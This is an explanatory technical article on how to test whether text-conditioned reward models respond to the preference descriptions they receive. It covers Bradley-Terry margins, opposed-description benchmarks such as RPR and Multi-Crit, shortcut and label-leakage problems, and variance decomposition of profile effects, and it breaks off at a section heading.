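# Testing whether reward models respond to the preference descriptions they are given

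## What it means for a reward model to respond to a description

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's response to a prompt, or picks the better of two responses, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Some reward models, called text-conditioned reward models, also receive a preference description, which is a text stating what counts as a good response in that case. The description may be a system message (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation), a list of criteria, or a profile of one user.

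A reward model can take a description as input and still rank the responses exactly as it would without the description. A single score does not show whether this is happening, so testers change the description, keep the prompt and responses fixed, and compare the scores.

### Scores, choices and the Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models are language models fine-tuned (trained further) on pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. A general language model that is only prompted to evaluate responses is called a judge. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and tests both kinds.

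A scalar reward model scores each response separately, given the prompt, and prefers the one with the higher score. Generative reward models and many judges instead read both responses together and write down which is better, often after some reasoning. The order of the responses can affect their verdict, so *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) randomizes it. In a pilot for *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), reversing the order changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons. A tester who changes the description and the order at the same time cannot tell which of them changed the verdict.

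Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference inside the brackets is called the margin, and the model prefers the first response when it is positive and the second when it is negative. The first response has a 50% chance of winning at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and 88% at a margin of 2. Training adjusts the model to make −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) small on average, where y⁺ is the response a person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a description that raises both scores by the same amount does not change the ranking.

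To include a description z, one replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y | z) and leaves the rest unchanged. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the training loss for personalized reward models this way, with z standing for information about the user. This notation makes z an input, but for a given x and y, the function can still return the same number for every z.

A judge that answers only "first" or "second" does not output a margin. If the tester can read the probability p that the judge gives to the first response, the tester can use log(p / (1 − p)) as the margin, since it inverts the formula above. Otherwise, the tester can observe only the margin's sign.

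### Preferences that reverse with circumstances

The description z is needed because people disagree about which response is better. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates between human annotators as low as about 65% on two-way choices. It explains the disagreement with a distinction from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A value judgment is "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Sen argued in 1967 that few value judgments are as basic as "thou shalt not kill", according to Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions*.

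Most judgments about chatbot responses are non-basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the person lives. An annotator who doesn't know has to assume something, and a model trained on the annotations learns that assumption.

Pitis and colleagues give an example in which the right choice depends entirely on the description. They built it for a dataset in which every preference reverses under some alternative description. Laid out as input to a text-conditioned reward model, with the criterion as a system message, it has these parts:

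| Part of the input | Content |
|---|---|
| System message (z) | A good response uses verified nutritional facts and historical data about pineapple and pizza |
| Prompt (x) | A request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza |
| Response y1 | An opening on vitamin C, fibre and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s |
| Response y2 | An opening on sales, wider customer appeal and pizzerias' supply chains |

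Under this system message, y1 should win. If the system message instead asks for the economic impact on the food industry, y2 should win, even though the prompt and both essays stay the same. The two messages are opposed descriptions. The same arrangement can supply training data. In *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making language models follow system messages, the rejected response in each example follows a different system message for the same instruction.

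### The default margin and what the description adds

Suppose a tester runs the pizza example twice, once with the system message and once without. Call the margin without any description M0, and the margin with description z M(z). Whatever separates them is the description's contribution, D(z):

M(z) = M0 + D(z)

M0 is the model's default preference between these two essays. The numbers below are invented, and M0 is 2.0 in favour of the nutrition essay.

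| Case | M0 | D(z) | M(z) | Chance given to nutrition essay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | +2.0 | none | +2.0 | 88% | Nutrition |
| Nutrition wanted | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 | 92% | Nutrition (right) |
| Economics wanted, weak effect | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.8 | 69% | Nutrition (wrong) |
| Economics wanted, strong effect | +2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 27% | Economics (right) |

In the weak case, the description clearly affected the model, moving the margin by 1.2 in the right direction and cutting the nutrition essay's chance from 88% to 69%, but the model still returned its default verdict. A verdict changes only when D(z) is opposite in sign to M0 and larger in size. Pitis and colleagues were surprised to find that models sometimes "completely ignore additional context and return their unconditioned prediction". An unchanged verdict alone cannot show whether D(z) was near zero or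 merely too small to outweigh M0.

Margins can show that a model responds to descriptions even when its verdicts don't. Under opposed descriptions zA and zB, M(zA) − M(zB) = D(zA) − D(zB), because the default margin M0 cancels. With the weak effect, this difference is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, which is in the right direction. But the model gets only one of the two verdicts right, as would a model that ignores descriptions. To get both right, it needs a positive margin under zA and a negative one under zB, which is hard when M0 is large, whether positive or negative.

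Pitis and colleagues define the ideal M0, the margin without a description, as the average of the margins under all the descriptions that might apply, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. D(z) then averages to zero, and M0 amounts to a best guess about who is asking. They also point out that standard training on human preferences does not produce this average, so a real model's M0 may be skewed in ways that no sensible guess would justify.

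Real models favour some kinds of answers by default. In 2025, Ghate and colleagues tested six models without giving them a user description: the judges GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and two fine-tuned Skywork reward models. The models favoured secular answers over traditional ones, for instance answers that gave God little importance. Most of them also preferred long, confident answers, though Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred short ones.

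Whether such a default does harm depends on the user. In 2024 Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the same test pairs as five invented users would, then scored their own 7-billion-parameter reward model against those labels. Without any profile, the model agreed with the second user on 78% of pairs and with the third on 31%, well below chance. Supplying the full profiles raised these figures to 92% and 82%. Matching the third user required the model to reverse its default choice on most pairs, while matching the second required few reversals. An audit that included only users like the second would therefore show high accuracy but reveal almost nothing about D(z).

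### Sensitivity, correctness and specificity

"Does the model respond to the description?" runs together three questions, and a model can pass on one and fail on another.

Sensitivity is whether the output changes at all when the description changes. Adding a description also makes the input longer and changes its wording, and either could shift the scores regardless of what the description says. Hong and colleagues controlled for this on a reward model they fine-tuned from the Hunyuan-3 language model. Each profile describes a person in one sentence covering seven traits, such as age, region, schooling and how readily the person gives a thumbs-down. An empty placebo profile changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Reversing all seven traits changed it by 7.26 points, and by 17.36 on pairs that differed in how well the response fitted the user's preferred style. The model's accuracy therefore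 depends on the profile's content rather than its mere presence.

A reward model responds correctly when a change in the description moves its predictions in the right direction, and a model can be sensitive to the description without doing this. Wang and colleagues studied reward models whose profile is a list of the user's past choices, each a pair of responses with one labelled as chosen. Adding the list raised a Qwen model's accuracy on one training set from 48% to 97%, so the model was certainly using it, but this doesn't show that the model understood the list, because training accuracy can reflect memorization. They then reversed the labels, so that the same list described a user with opposite tastes. On average, 85.95% of the predictions that had been right before the reversal did not change. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the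 user has asked before, and ignore which response the user liked.

A profile can also move verdicts in the wrong direction. When Ma and colleagues pasted users' raw histories into the input of standard reward models, the models were less accurate than they were with no profile. The reward model from *UXBench Pro* is sensitive to profiles, but it is not clear that its verdicts move in the right direction. A stricter test of whether it interprets users' technical proficiency correctly gave no significant result (258 pairs, a difference of −2.3 points, p = 0.34).

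Specificity is the hardest of the three to establish. A reward model's response is specific if its verdict changes because of the user's preferences rather than something that accompanies them. If the person who wants the economics essay has a history full of business questions, a reward model might favour that essay because its vocabulary resembles the history, regardless of what the person values in an essay. The model would choose correctly for this person but fail for an accountant who asks business questions all day and wants to read about vitamins.

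Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much of an apparent personal effect can come from topic. Their system uses a user's history to sort news articles into categories. It is not a reward model, but the same difficulty applies to reward models. Replacing the user's history with a random other user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. Replacing it with other users' articles that matched the original in category and had similar text lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, so most of the apparent benefit of the user's own history came from its subject matter.

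There is less evidence for reward models themselves. Hong and colleagues had their reward model compare answers that assistants had written with and without access to the user's profile. When the reward model could not see the profile, it preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons, a share that fell to 54.8% when it could see the profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift, so that much of the effect depended on the profile matching the user. The rest did not, perhaps because many users in the benchmark resemble one another.

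### Training against a reward that ignores the description

Developers mostly use a reward model's scores to steer a policy, the language model that writes the responses. Ma and colleagues test the two usual ways of doing this. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes several candidates (16 in their experiments) and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

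If D(z) is zero for every pair of candidates, best-of-N picks the same candidate whatever the description. Under PPO, the policy may see the description in its prompt, but following it brings no extra reward, so the policy learns the default preference for everyone. The product still looks personalized from outside, because the input includes a profile and users whose tastes match the default are satisfied.

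*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest example of the problem. One user prefers a formal response to a casual one, and another prefers the reverse. A shared reward fitted to both users gives the two responses about the same score, which satisfies neither user. Wang and colleagues note that when more users hold one preference than the other, the shared reward favours the majority.

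A description effect too weak to change verdicts can still be useful. PPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so a small D(z) moves the policy slightly towards what the user asked for. In best-of-N, it can decide between nearly tied candidates. But the policy maximizes the sum of the default score and the description's effect, so where the default score dominates, the policy will end up close to the default.

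*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of privacy judgments by AI agents, shows how much the text in a reward model's input can matter. Training with an untrained judge as the reward made the policy worse than it was before. The same judge became the strongest reward source in the study when its input included human annotations for each prompt. Those annotations address the specific case being judged, which makes them far easier to use than a general profile of a user.

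## Choosing test pairs that cannot be answered without the description

The first step of an audit is to run the test without the preference description. The tester gives the model each prompt with its two responses and measures the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. If this no-description accuracy is high, a high score with the description is weak evidence that the description had any effect.

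Pitis and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 on several datasets, with very different results. Preference Bench has 1,998 pairs generated by GPT-4, each with a written criterion. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, ranked 88.8% of them correctly without the criterion and 91.0% with it. On the team's own dataset, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), where the right choice depends on the criterion, UltraRM's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.6%. The criterion therefore added 2.2 points on Preference Bench and 35.3 on RPR, a difference that can't be seen from the scores with the criterion alone.

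On Preference Bench, the response that satisfies the criterion is usually the one a model would favour anyway, so the default margin M0 already has the right sign. The verdict would be the same whether the description's contribution D(z) was zero or large and in the same direction. Prometheus-2, a judge trained on criteria of this kind, scored 95.1% with the criterion and 95.0% without it. Llama 3 8B scored slightly lower with the criterion (82.7%) than without it (83.1%).

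Test pairs labelled by humans can still be answerable without the description. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which only one response fulfils a stated principle. They kept a label only if three human annotators agreed on it. A conventional reward model that reads no principle scored 89.5%, and one they had trained to read principles scored 91.6%. The principles mostly concern faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as incorrect information, missing requirements and awkward phrasing. On accuracy of information, the model that reads no principle scored higher, with 91.5% against 89.4%. Reading the principle helped most on avoiding repetition, where the score rose from 89.7% to 100%.

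*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents RABench, which falls between these cases and RPR. It pairs 50 principles, such as a preference for an encouraging tone, with prompts from an older benchmark. Ten language models each wrote a response meant to follow the principle, and the reward model has to rank the responses. The test contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. RewardAnything-8B, a reward model trained to follow principles, ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, which is 31.9 points above chance. A version trained and tested without principles ranked 67.4% correctly, so a model can gain more than half of those points without seeing a principle.

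| Test set | Model | Without description | With description | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Bench | UltraRM | 88.8% | 91.0% | 2.2 |
| PrincipleBench | Two separately trained models | 89.5% | 91.6% | 2.1 |
| RABench | RewardAnything-8B, trained with and without principles | 67.4% | 81.9% | 14.5 |
| RPR criteria | UltraRM | 52.3% | 87.6% | 35.3 |

The two middle rows compare separately trained models, while the UltraRM rows delete the description from one model's input. Deleting the description shows what that model does by default. Training a second model without descriptions shows how well a model can answer by learning regularities in the dataset. For an audit of one existing reward model, deleting the description is the relevant test, and it takes only one extra run.

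### How RPR makes the preference reverse

RPR keeps no-description accuracy near 50% by giving every pair of responses two opposed descriptions. Pitis and colleagues began with the prompts in UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and removed those with a definite correct answer, which left 42,000. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, so that the first response would be clearly better under the first criterion and the second under the second. Its instructions called for criteria that reasonable people might hold and responses that they would both consider high in quality.

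The instructions also ruled out criteria that are direct opposites, such as conciseness and detail. To keep the criteria varied, GPT-4 Turbo had to choose from six categories drawn from a list of 40 that includes humour, legal compliance and scientific rigour. It was then instructed to check its own proposals against the requirements and reject doubtful ones, which left about 32,000 prompts.

Next, it turned each criterion into a scenario of at most 100 words that implies the criterion without stating it. After another round of filtering, Pitis and colleagues discarded any pair that had lost one of its halves. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common. Each pair contains two preferences, one for each description, so the dataset has over 20,000 preferences.

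The pineapple-pizza example comes from this dataset. Its scenario version replaces the nutrition criterion with a high-school student writing about a food controversy for a nutrition class, and the economics criterion with a student preparing for a national business-studies competition. A model that sees no description may still score one essay higher, but that essay is the correct choice for only one of the two students.

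To check the labels, Pitis and colleagues answered 100 randomly chosen questions from each version without seeing the intended answers. Their answers matched the labels on 97% of the criteria questions and 95% of the scenario questions. The samples are small and the checkers had designed the dataset, but the agreement is far above the roughly 65% that annotators can reach on ordinary preference pairs.

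### Scores fall as descriptions become less specific

Pitis and colleagues tested eight models with no training on RPR. They used the criteria, the scenarios and five user profiles, as well as a separate dataset called Multifaceted Bench. The table gives accuracy with the description included.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Five profiles, average | Multifaceted Bench |
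|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| UltraRM 13B | 87.6% | 77.3% | 74.6% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 85.0% | 74.5% | 75.9% | 61.6% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 79.9% | 67.5% | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 66.9% | 63.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.9% | 63.4% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

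Without a description, the same models scored between 49.4% and 52.3% on RPR, and between 49.6% and 57.3% on Multifaceted Bench. Almost everything above 50% in the RPR criteria and scenario columns therefore comes from the description.

Every model did worse on scenarios than on criteria, by 4.5 to 15.3 points. A criterion names the deciding feature, so the model only has to find which response has it. With a scenario, the model must first infer what the person in that situation would want. A profile makes the task even harder for most models because it covers every prompt. Most of its content is irrelevant to any given pair, and for some pairs it may not determine which response is preferred. Pitis and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a description that names the preferred response. Any model could follow that description, but whoever writes it must already know the answer.

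Unreliable labels may also explain part of the fall. Label errors probably matter little for scenarios, since a model fine-tuned on RPR's training pairs reached 96.2% on them. The profile labels seem less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo assigned them by comparing the two responses and reasoning about the choice, but when Pitis and colleagues later tested it with the same profiles, it matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time. In that test, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10 without reasoning first, and ties were broken at random. Label errors and the coarse rating method could both have lowered this score, so it does not mean that the model misread 26% of the profiles.

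The profiles also show why average no-description accuracy can mislead. Without a profile, the fine-tuned model agreed with one user on 78% of pairs and with another on 31%, but its average across all five users was 52.8%, close to chance. A tester should therefore calculate no-description accuracy separately for each description or user.

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced Multifaceted Bench, which they built to test models that write responses. They took 315 instructions from five existing benchmarks and used a proprietary language model to help write three system messages for each. After human annotators checked the results, 921 combinations of instruction and system message remained. Each system message blends several values. For example, one from the related training set specifies a Python mentor who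 gives code straight away, assumes basic programming knowledge, shows more than one solution and respects a code of ethics.

Pitis and colleagues made 918 test pairs by matching responses to the same instruction that had different system messages. The response written for the system message in the input is labelled correct. This label is weaker than RPR's, because a response written for one message can also suit another. For example, if commented code suits two of the three messages, a reward model could reasonably choose the "wrong" response. Pitis and colleagues suggest that scores may be lower on this set because nobody designed the pairs so that the preference would reverse. Their fine-tuned model scored 78.7% on this set and 98.5% on RPR criteria. That gap fits their explanation, but the model had also trained on RPR and not on this set.

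### What accuracy hides when both descriptions count

If a test includes both opposed descriptions for every prompt, its accuracy has a simple relationship to how often the verdict changes. Let b be the share of prompts on which the model is right under both descriptions, w the share on which it is wrong under both, and s the share on which it is right under exactly one. These add up to 1. Each prompt contributes two verdicts, so

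accuracy = (2b + s) / 2

and substituting s = 1 − b − w gives

accuracy = 1/2 + (b − w) / 2

The correct choice reverses when the description changes, so a model that is right under exactly one description must have chosen the same response both times. So s is the share of prompts on which changing the description did not change the model's choice.

Suppose a model judges 500 prompts under both descriptions. It is right under both on 310, right under one on 180 and wrong under both on 10. That makes 620 + 180 = 800 correct verdicts out of 1,000, or 80%. The formula agrees, since 1/2 + (0.62 − 0.02)/2 = 0.80. Yet on 180 of the 500 prompts, or 36%, the model gave the same verdict whatever the description. Other invented models can reach the same accuracy in different ways:

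| Model | Right under both | Right under one | Wrong under both | Accuracy | Verdict never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 180 | 10 | 80% | 36% |
| B | 300 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 40% |
| C | 400 | 0 | 100 | 80% | 0% |

Model B never changes its verdict in the wrong direction, but it keeps its default on two prompts in five. Model C changes its verdict every time and gets both answers backwards on a fifth of prompts. Descriptions need to have a larger effect on B, while C needs to interpret them better, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these problems. Rearranging the formula gives s = 2(1 − accuracy − w), so at 80% accuracy the share of unchanged verdicts can be anything from 0 to 40%. A tester should report b, s and w as well as accuracy.

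The formula holds only if the test counts both descriptions for every pair of responses, and RPR's published figures appear to leave one out. A reward model that scores responses separately and sees no description gives the same two scores each time. It would be right for exactly one of the two descriptions, so its accuracy would be exactly 50% unless there were ties. UltraRM scored 52.3% without a description, which suggests that Pitis and colleagues counted one description per pair. The extra 2.3 points are unremarkable in a sample of 1,000, where the standard error is about 1.6 points. But if they counted only one description, nobody can work out from UltraRM's 87.6% how many of its verdicts reversed. The dataset includes both descriptions for every pair, so anyone who has the models can run the test with the other one.

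### Opposed criteria with human labels

The most informative recent test of this kind is *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which tests judges that evaluate responses about images. Nine doctoral students in computer science compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy or expressiveness, with three students judging each case. On 315 of the 425 prompts, at least two criteria favour different responses, which gives 782 opposed pairs of criteria. The test includes open-ended tasks, such as describing a picture, and reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems with a diagram.

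One of its measures, the conflict matching rate, is the share of opposed pairs that the judge gets right under both criteria (b in the formula above). A judge that ignores the criterion scores 0, and one that guesses each verdict at random scores 25% on average.

| Judge | Average accuracy, open-ended | Right under both, open-ended | Right under both, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 44.9% | 55.2% |
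| o4-mini | 69.7% | 43.1% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 38.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 8.4% | 13.2% |

Among the 25 models, GPT-4o scored highest on open-ended tasks, at 44.9%, and o4-mini scored highest on reasoning tasks, at 65.8%. Average accuracy can conceal how poorly a judge follows the criteria. UnifiedReward-7B, a judge fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has slightly higher average accuracy on open-ended tasks than the original model, but its share of correct reversals is half as large. On 83.5% of the open-ended prompts with conflicting criteria, it gave the same verdict for both criteria in every opposed pair. Xiong and colleagues attribute the weakness of fine-tuned judges to training on single overall preferences. That is plausible, since such training rewards a judge for a good default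 verdict and never for changing that verdict to fit a criterion.

These figures describe difficult pairs. Xiong and colleagues discarded every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about overall quality, and kept mainly prompts with conflicting criteria. A judge would probably do better on pairs with more obvious differences. The test shows that strong judges in 2025 still had trouble with conflicting criteria. It dates from November 2025 and uses images with text, so it does not give a rate for text-only judges or later models.

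*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, applies the same idea but keeps the user's preference fixed and changes the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one situation and not in the other. Its selectivity measure is the rate at which the model uses the preference where it fits, minus the rate where it does not. A model that always or never uses the preference scores zero. When the model chooses between two replies, selectivity equals b − w, so accuracy is again 1/2 plus half the selectivity.

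### Shortcuts and faulty labels

Opposed descriptions remove the advantage of a good default, but a model can still pass by matching words. In the pizza example, the economics criterion mentions "economic impact", and the essay that should win contains the phrase "economic perspective". The scenario version is meant only to imply the criterion, but it describes a student who wants to highlight "the economic benefits" of the topping, and the same phrase appears in the essay. A program that counted the words each essay shares with the description could choose the right essay under both descriptions without understanding what the student needs.

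Pitis and colleagues accepted some of this risk to avoid ambiguous labels in RPR. They acknowledge that the right answer is rather easy to find once the description is available. A tester can measure the problem by running the word-counting program as a baseline. If it scores 80%, a reward model's 88% is weak evidence of understanding. Rewriting the descriptions so that they share no distinctive words with either response makes the test harder to pass by matching words.

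The description alone can also give away the answer when a judge grades single responses instead of comparing two. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict, from the grading criterion alone, whether a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would pass or fail a response. The classifiers beat chance on medical and general research questions, with some scores above 0.8 even after correction for the unequal numbers of passes and fails. The judge may still have used the responses, because a criterion that demands an exact starting dose may be hard for any response to meet, and a classifier can learn that such criteria usually lead to a fail. However, a judge could also agree with the correct grades fairly often just by learning which criteria are demanding. Comparing two responses in random order avoids this problem, since the criterion alone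 cannot reveal which response comes first.

No-description accuracy rises above 50% mainly because the two responses differ in general quality, and the way the responses are generated can introduce such differences. For reward-model training, *PersonaFeedback* (2025) used 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen response with the user's profile and the rejected one without it. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to favour whichever response looks tailored to someone, whether or not it fits the user's profile. The benchmark includes a condition with no profile, which would reveal this habit. Ma and colleagues instead matched the two responses on general quality and had people confirm the match.

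Deleting every pair that the model already gets right without the description leaves only pairs on which its default verdict is wrong, so any change of verdict counts as a success, even a random one. Also testing each pair with the opposed description is safer, because random changes then lower accuracy under one description as much as they raise it under the other.

Labels written by language models can contain the models' own errors. In RABench, four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored the responses, and an algorithm looked for rankings that at least three of them supported. Two people then checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. Three of the four labelling models were also evaluated on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 82.5%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 80.7%. These scores may partly reflect agreement with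 the models' own earlier judgments, though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.8%, with no obvious advantage from having labelled the data.

A model that writes descriptions can also leak the answer. Pitis and colleagues added criteria to 1,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. When GPT-4 wrote each criterion without knowing which response the person had chosen, UltraRM's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.7%. When GPT-4 knew the choice, UltraRM's accuracy rose to 85.8%. The larger gain shows that UltraRM can use an informative criterion, but it overstates how much a description written in advance would help.

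Even a well-built test has some wrong labels, so a perfect model would score below 100%. If 97% of labels are correct, as the human check of RPR's criteria suggests, it would score 97%. It would be marked correct under both descriptions on only about 94% of prompts, assuming the errors are independent, because both labels must be right.

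## Separating score shifts from changes in ranking

When the profile changes, a reward model's scores often move a lot. But if every response's score shifts by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the model has not personalized anything. A tester who can read the scores therefore can't replace the opposed pairs with a check for whether the scores move.

### The four parts of a score

Take one prompt with several profiles and several responses, and score every response under every profile. The scores form a grid with a row for each profile and a column for each response. A two-way decomposition splits each score into four parts:

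s(p, j) = μ + a(j) + b(p) + c(p, j)

Here μ is the mean of the whole grid. The response effect a(j) is the mean of column j minus μ, which measures how well response j scores across profiles. The profile effect b(p) is the mean of row p minus μ, which measures how much profile p raises or lowers scores across responses. The interaction c(p, j) is the remainder, which is positive when response j scores higher under profile p than μ + a(j) + b(p).

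For a user with profile p, the margin between responses j and k is

s(p, j) − s(p, k) = [a(j) − a(k)] + [c(p, j) − c(p, k)]

Both scores contain μ and b(p), so these cancel in the difference. The response effects are the same for every user, so two users can get different rankings only if their interaction terms differ. The first bracket works like the default margin M0, except that it averages over the profiles in the grid, and the second works like D(z).

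Suppose three models score the two pizza essays for the nutrition student and the business student. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Student | Nutrition essay | Economics essay | Margin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nutrition | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | Nutrition |
| 1 | Business | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | Nutrition |
| 2 | Nutrition | 6.5 | 3.5 | +3.0 | Nutrition |
| 2 | Business | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | Nutrition |
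| 3 | Nutrition | 7.5 | 2.5 | +5.0 | Nutrition |
| 3 | Business | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | Economics |

All three models have a mean of 3.5, response effects of ±1.0 and profile effects of ±1.5, so changing the student moves the average score by 3 points in each. They differ only in the interaction, which is 0 in Model 1, ±0.5 in Model 2 and ±1.5 in Model 3. In Model 3, the nutrition student's score for the nutrition essay is 3.5 + 1.0 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 7.5. In a grid of this size, changing the student reverses the winner only when the interaction is larger than the response effect, which happens only in Model 3.

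Squaring each effect gives its contribution to the variance. In Model 1, the profile effect accounts for 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, of the variance but does not influence any verdict. It is more useful to leave out the profile effect and divide the interaction variance by the sum of the interaction and response variances. This gives 0% for Model 1, 20% for Model 2 and 69% for Model 3.

A judge that samples its answers may score the same cell differently on a second run. With one score per cell, this noise counts as interaction and makes the model look more personalized than it is, so the tester should score each cell several times.

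### Training does not fix the size of the profile effect

A large profile effect is not even evidence that a reward model has learned something about users. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that adding to a reward any term f(x) that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is optimal when training maximizes the reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. That policy is

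π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x) / β), which cancels.

In a text-conditioned reward model, the profile is part of the prompt, so the profile effect is a term of this kind. Bradley-Terry training neither rewards nor penalizes it, so two equally accurate reward models can have profile effects of different sizes or opposite signs.

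### A recommender that reads profiles but barely reranks

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, measured the decomposition in a trained recommender rather than a reward model. The recommender predicts how many stars, from 1 to 5, a user will give a film or television programme. One language model writes a profile of the user from their past reviews. A second, by default the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, predicts the rating from the profile and the item's details. This resembles scoring responses under a preference description, with films and programmes in place of responses.

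They predicted ratings for 25 real profiles and 24 items:

| Item details given | Item effect | Profile effect | Interaction | Interaction's share without the profile effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 48.3% | 47.6% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Title and description | 35.5% | 48.5% | 16.1% | 31% |

The profile explains nearly half the variance in both cases, mostly by raising or lowering all of a user's predicted ratings. Adding film descriptions roughly quadruples the interaction between profile and film, which makes sense because a title often does not reveal whether a film suits a given taste.

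Next, they edited a profile that expressed a liking for romantic comedies. One edit added action scenes and thrillers, and another replaced the romance with crime and mystery. The model then rated 110 items each from romance, action and crime, all shown with their descriptions. The action edit raised predicted ratings by an average of 0.195 stars and the crime edit by 0.070, both far more than chance would explain. But all three genres rose by about the same amount, so a user who replaced romance with crime in the profile would see almost the same list. Crime items climbed an average of 3.9 places out of 330, which was not statistically significant, and their share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%.

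The edit does show up in the model's internal activations. Mamie and van den Bergh pushed these activations directly from romance towards crime until the probability of a crime fan, according to a classifier reading them, rose from 6% to 100%, but crime items moved by at most 0.2 places in the ranking.

Descriptions raised the interaction from 4.1% to 16.1% but did not make the rankings more accurate. For each of 200 users, the model ranked one item the user had chosen among 99 the user had never interacted with. A random ranking would put the chosen item at the 50th percentile on average. The model put it at the 54th with titles alone and at the 51st with descriptions. Personalization requires interaction, but a model whose scores show it can still rank the wrong items highly.

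Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. The data contain only items that users chose and rated, so the model can reduce its error by learning which users rate generously and which items their raters like, without learning which users prefer which items. Their baselines support this explanation. Matrix factorization, an older method that does not use text, put the chosen item at the 55th percentile when trained to predict ratings and at the 81st when trained to rank items. A reward model trained on individual ratings could learn the same shortcut, but one trained on pairs gains nothing from learning which users are generous, so its variance shares could be quite different.

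Human opinions show the opposite pattern. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered some of the same questions twice, a median of four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, stable differences between people made up 61.2% of the remaining variance, with 6.4 points from a general tendency to answer high or low (the person effect) and 54.8 from reactions to particular questions (the interaction). The interaction was about 8.5 times as large as the person effect, whereas the recommender's profile effect was 3 to 12 times as large as its interaction. Survey questions are not chatbot responses, but a reward model whose profiles mostly shift all scores together is probably missing most of what distinguishes its users.

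Richer profiles may not be enough to recover the stable interaction. In a related dataset, GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier survey record and recovered an estimated 9% of it. Fine-tuning the model on human answers made its predictions vary almost as widely as real answers, but it then recovered less of the interaction.

### Scoring one response under several profiles

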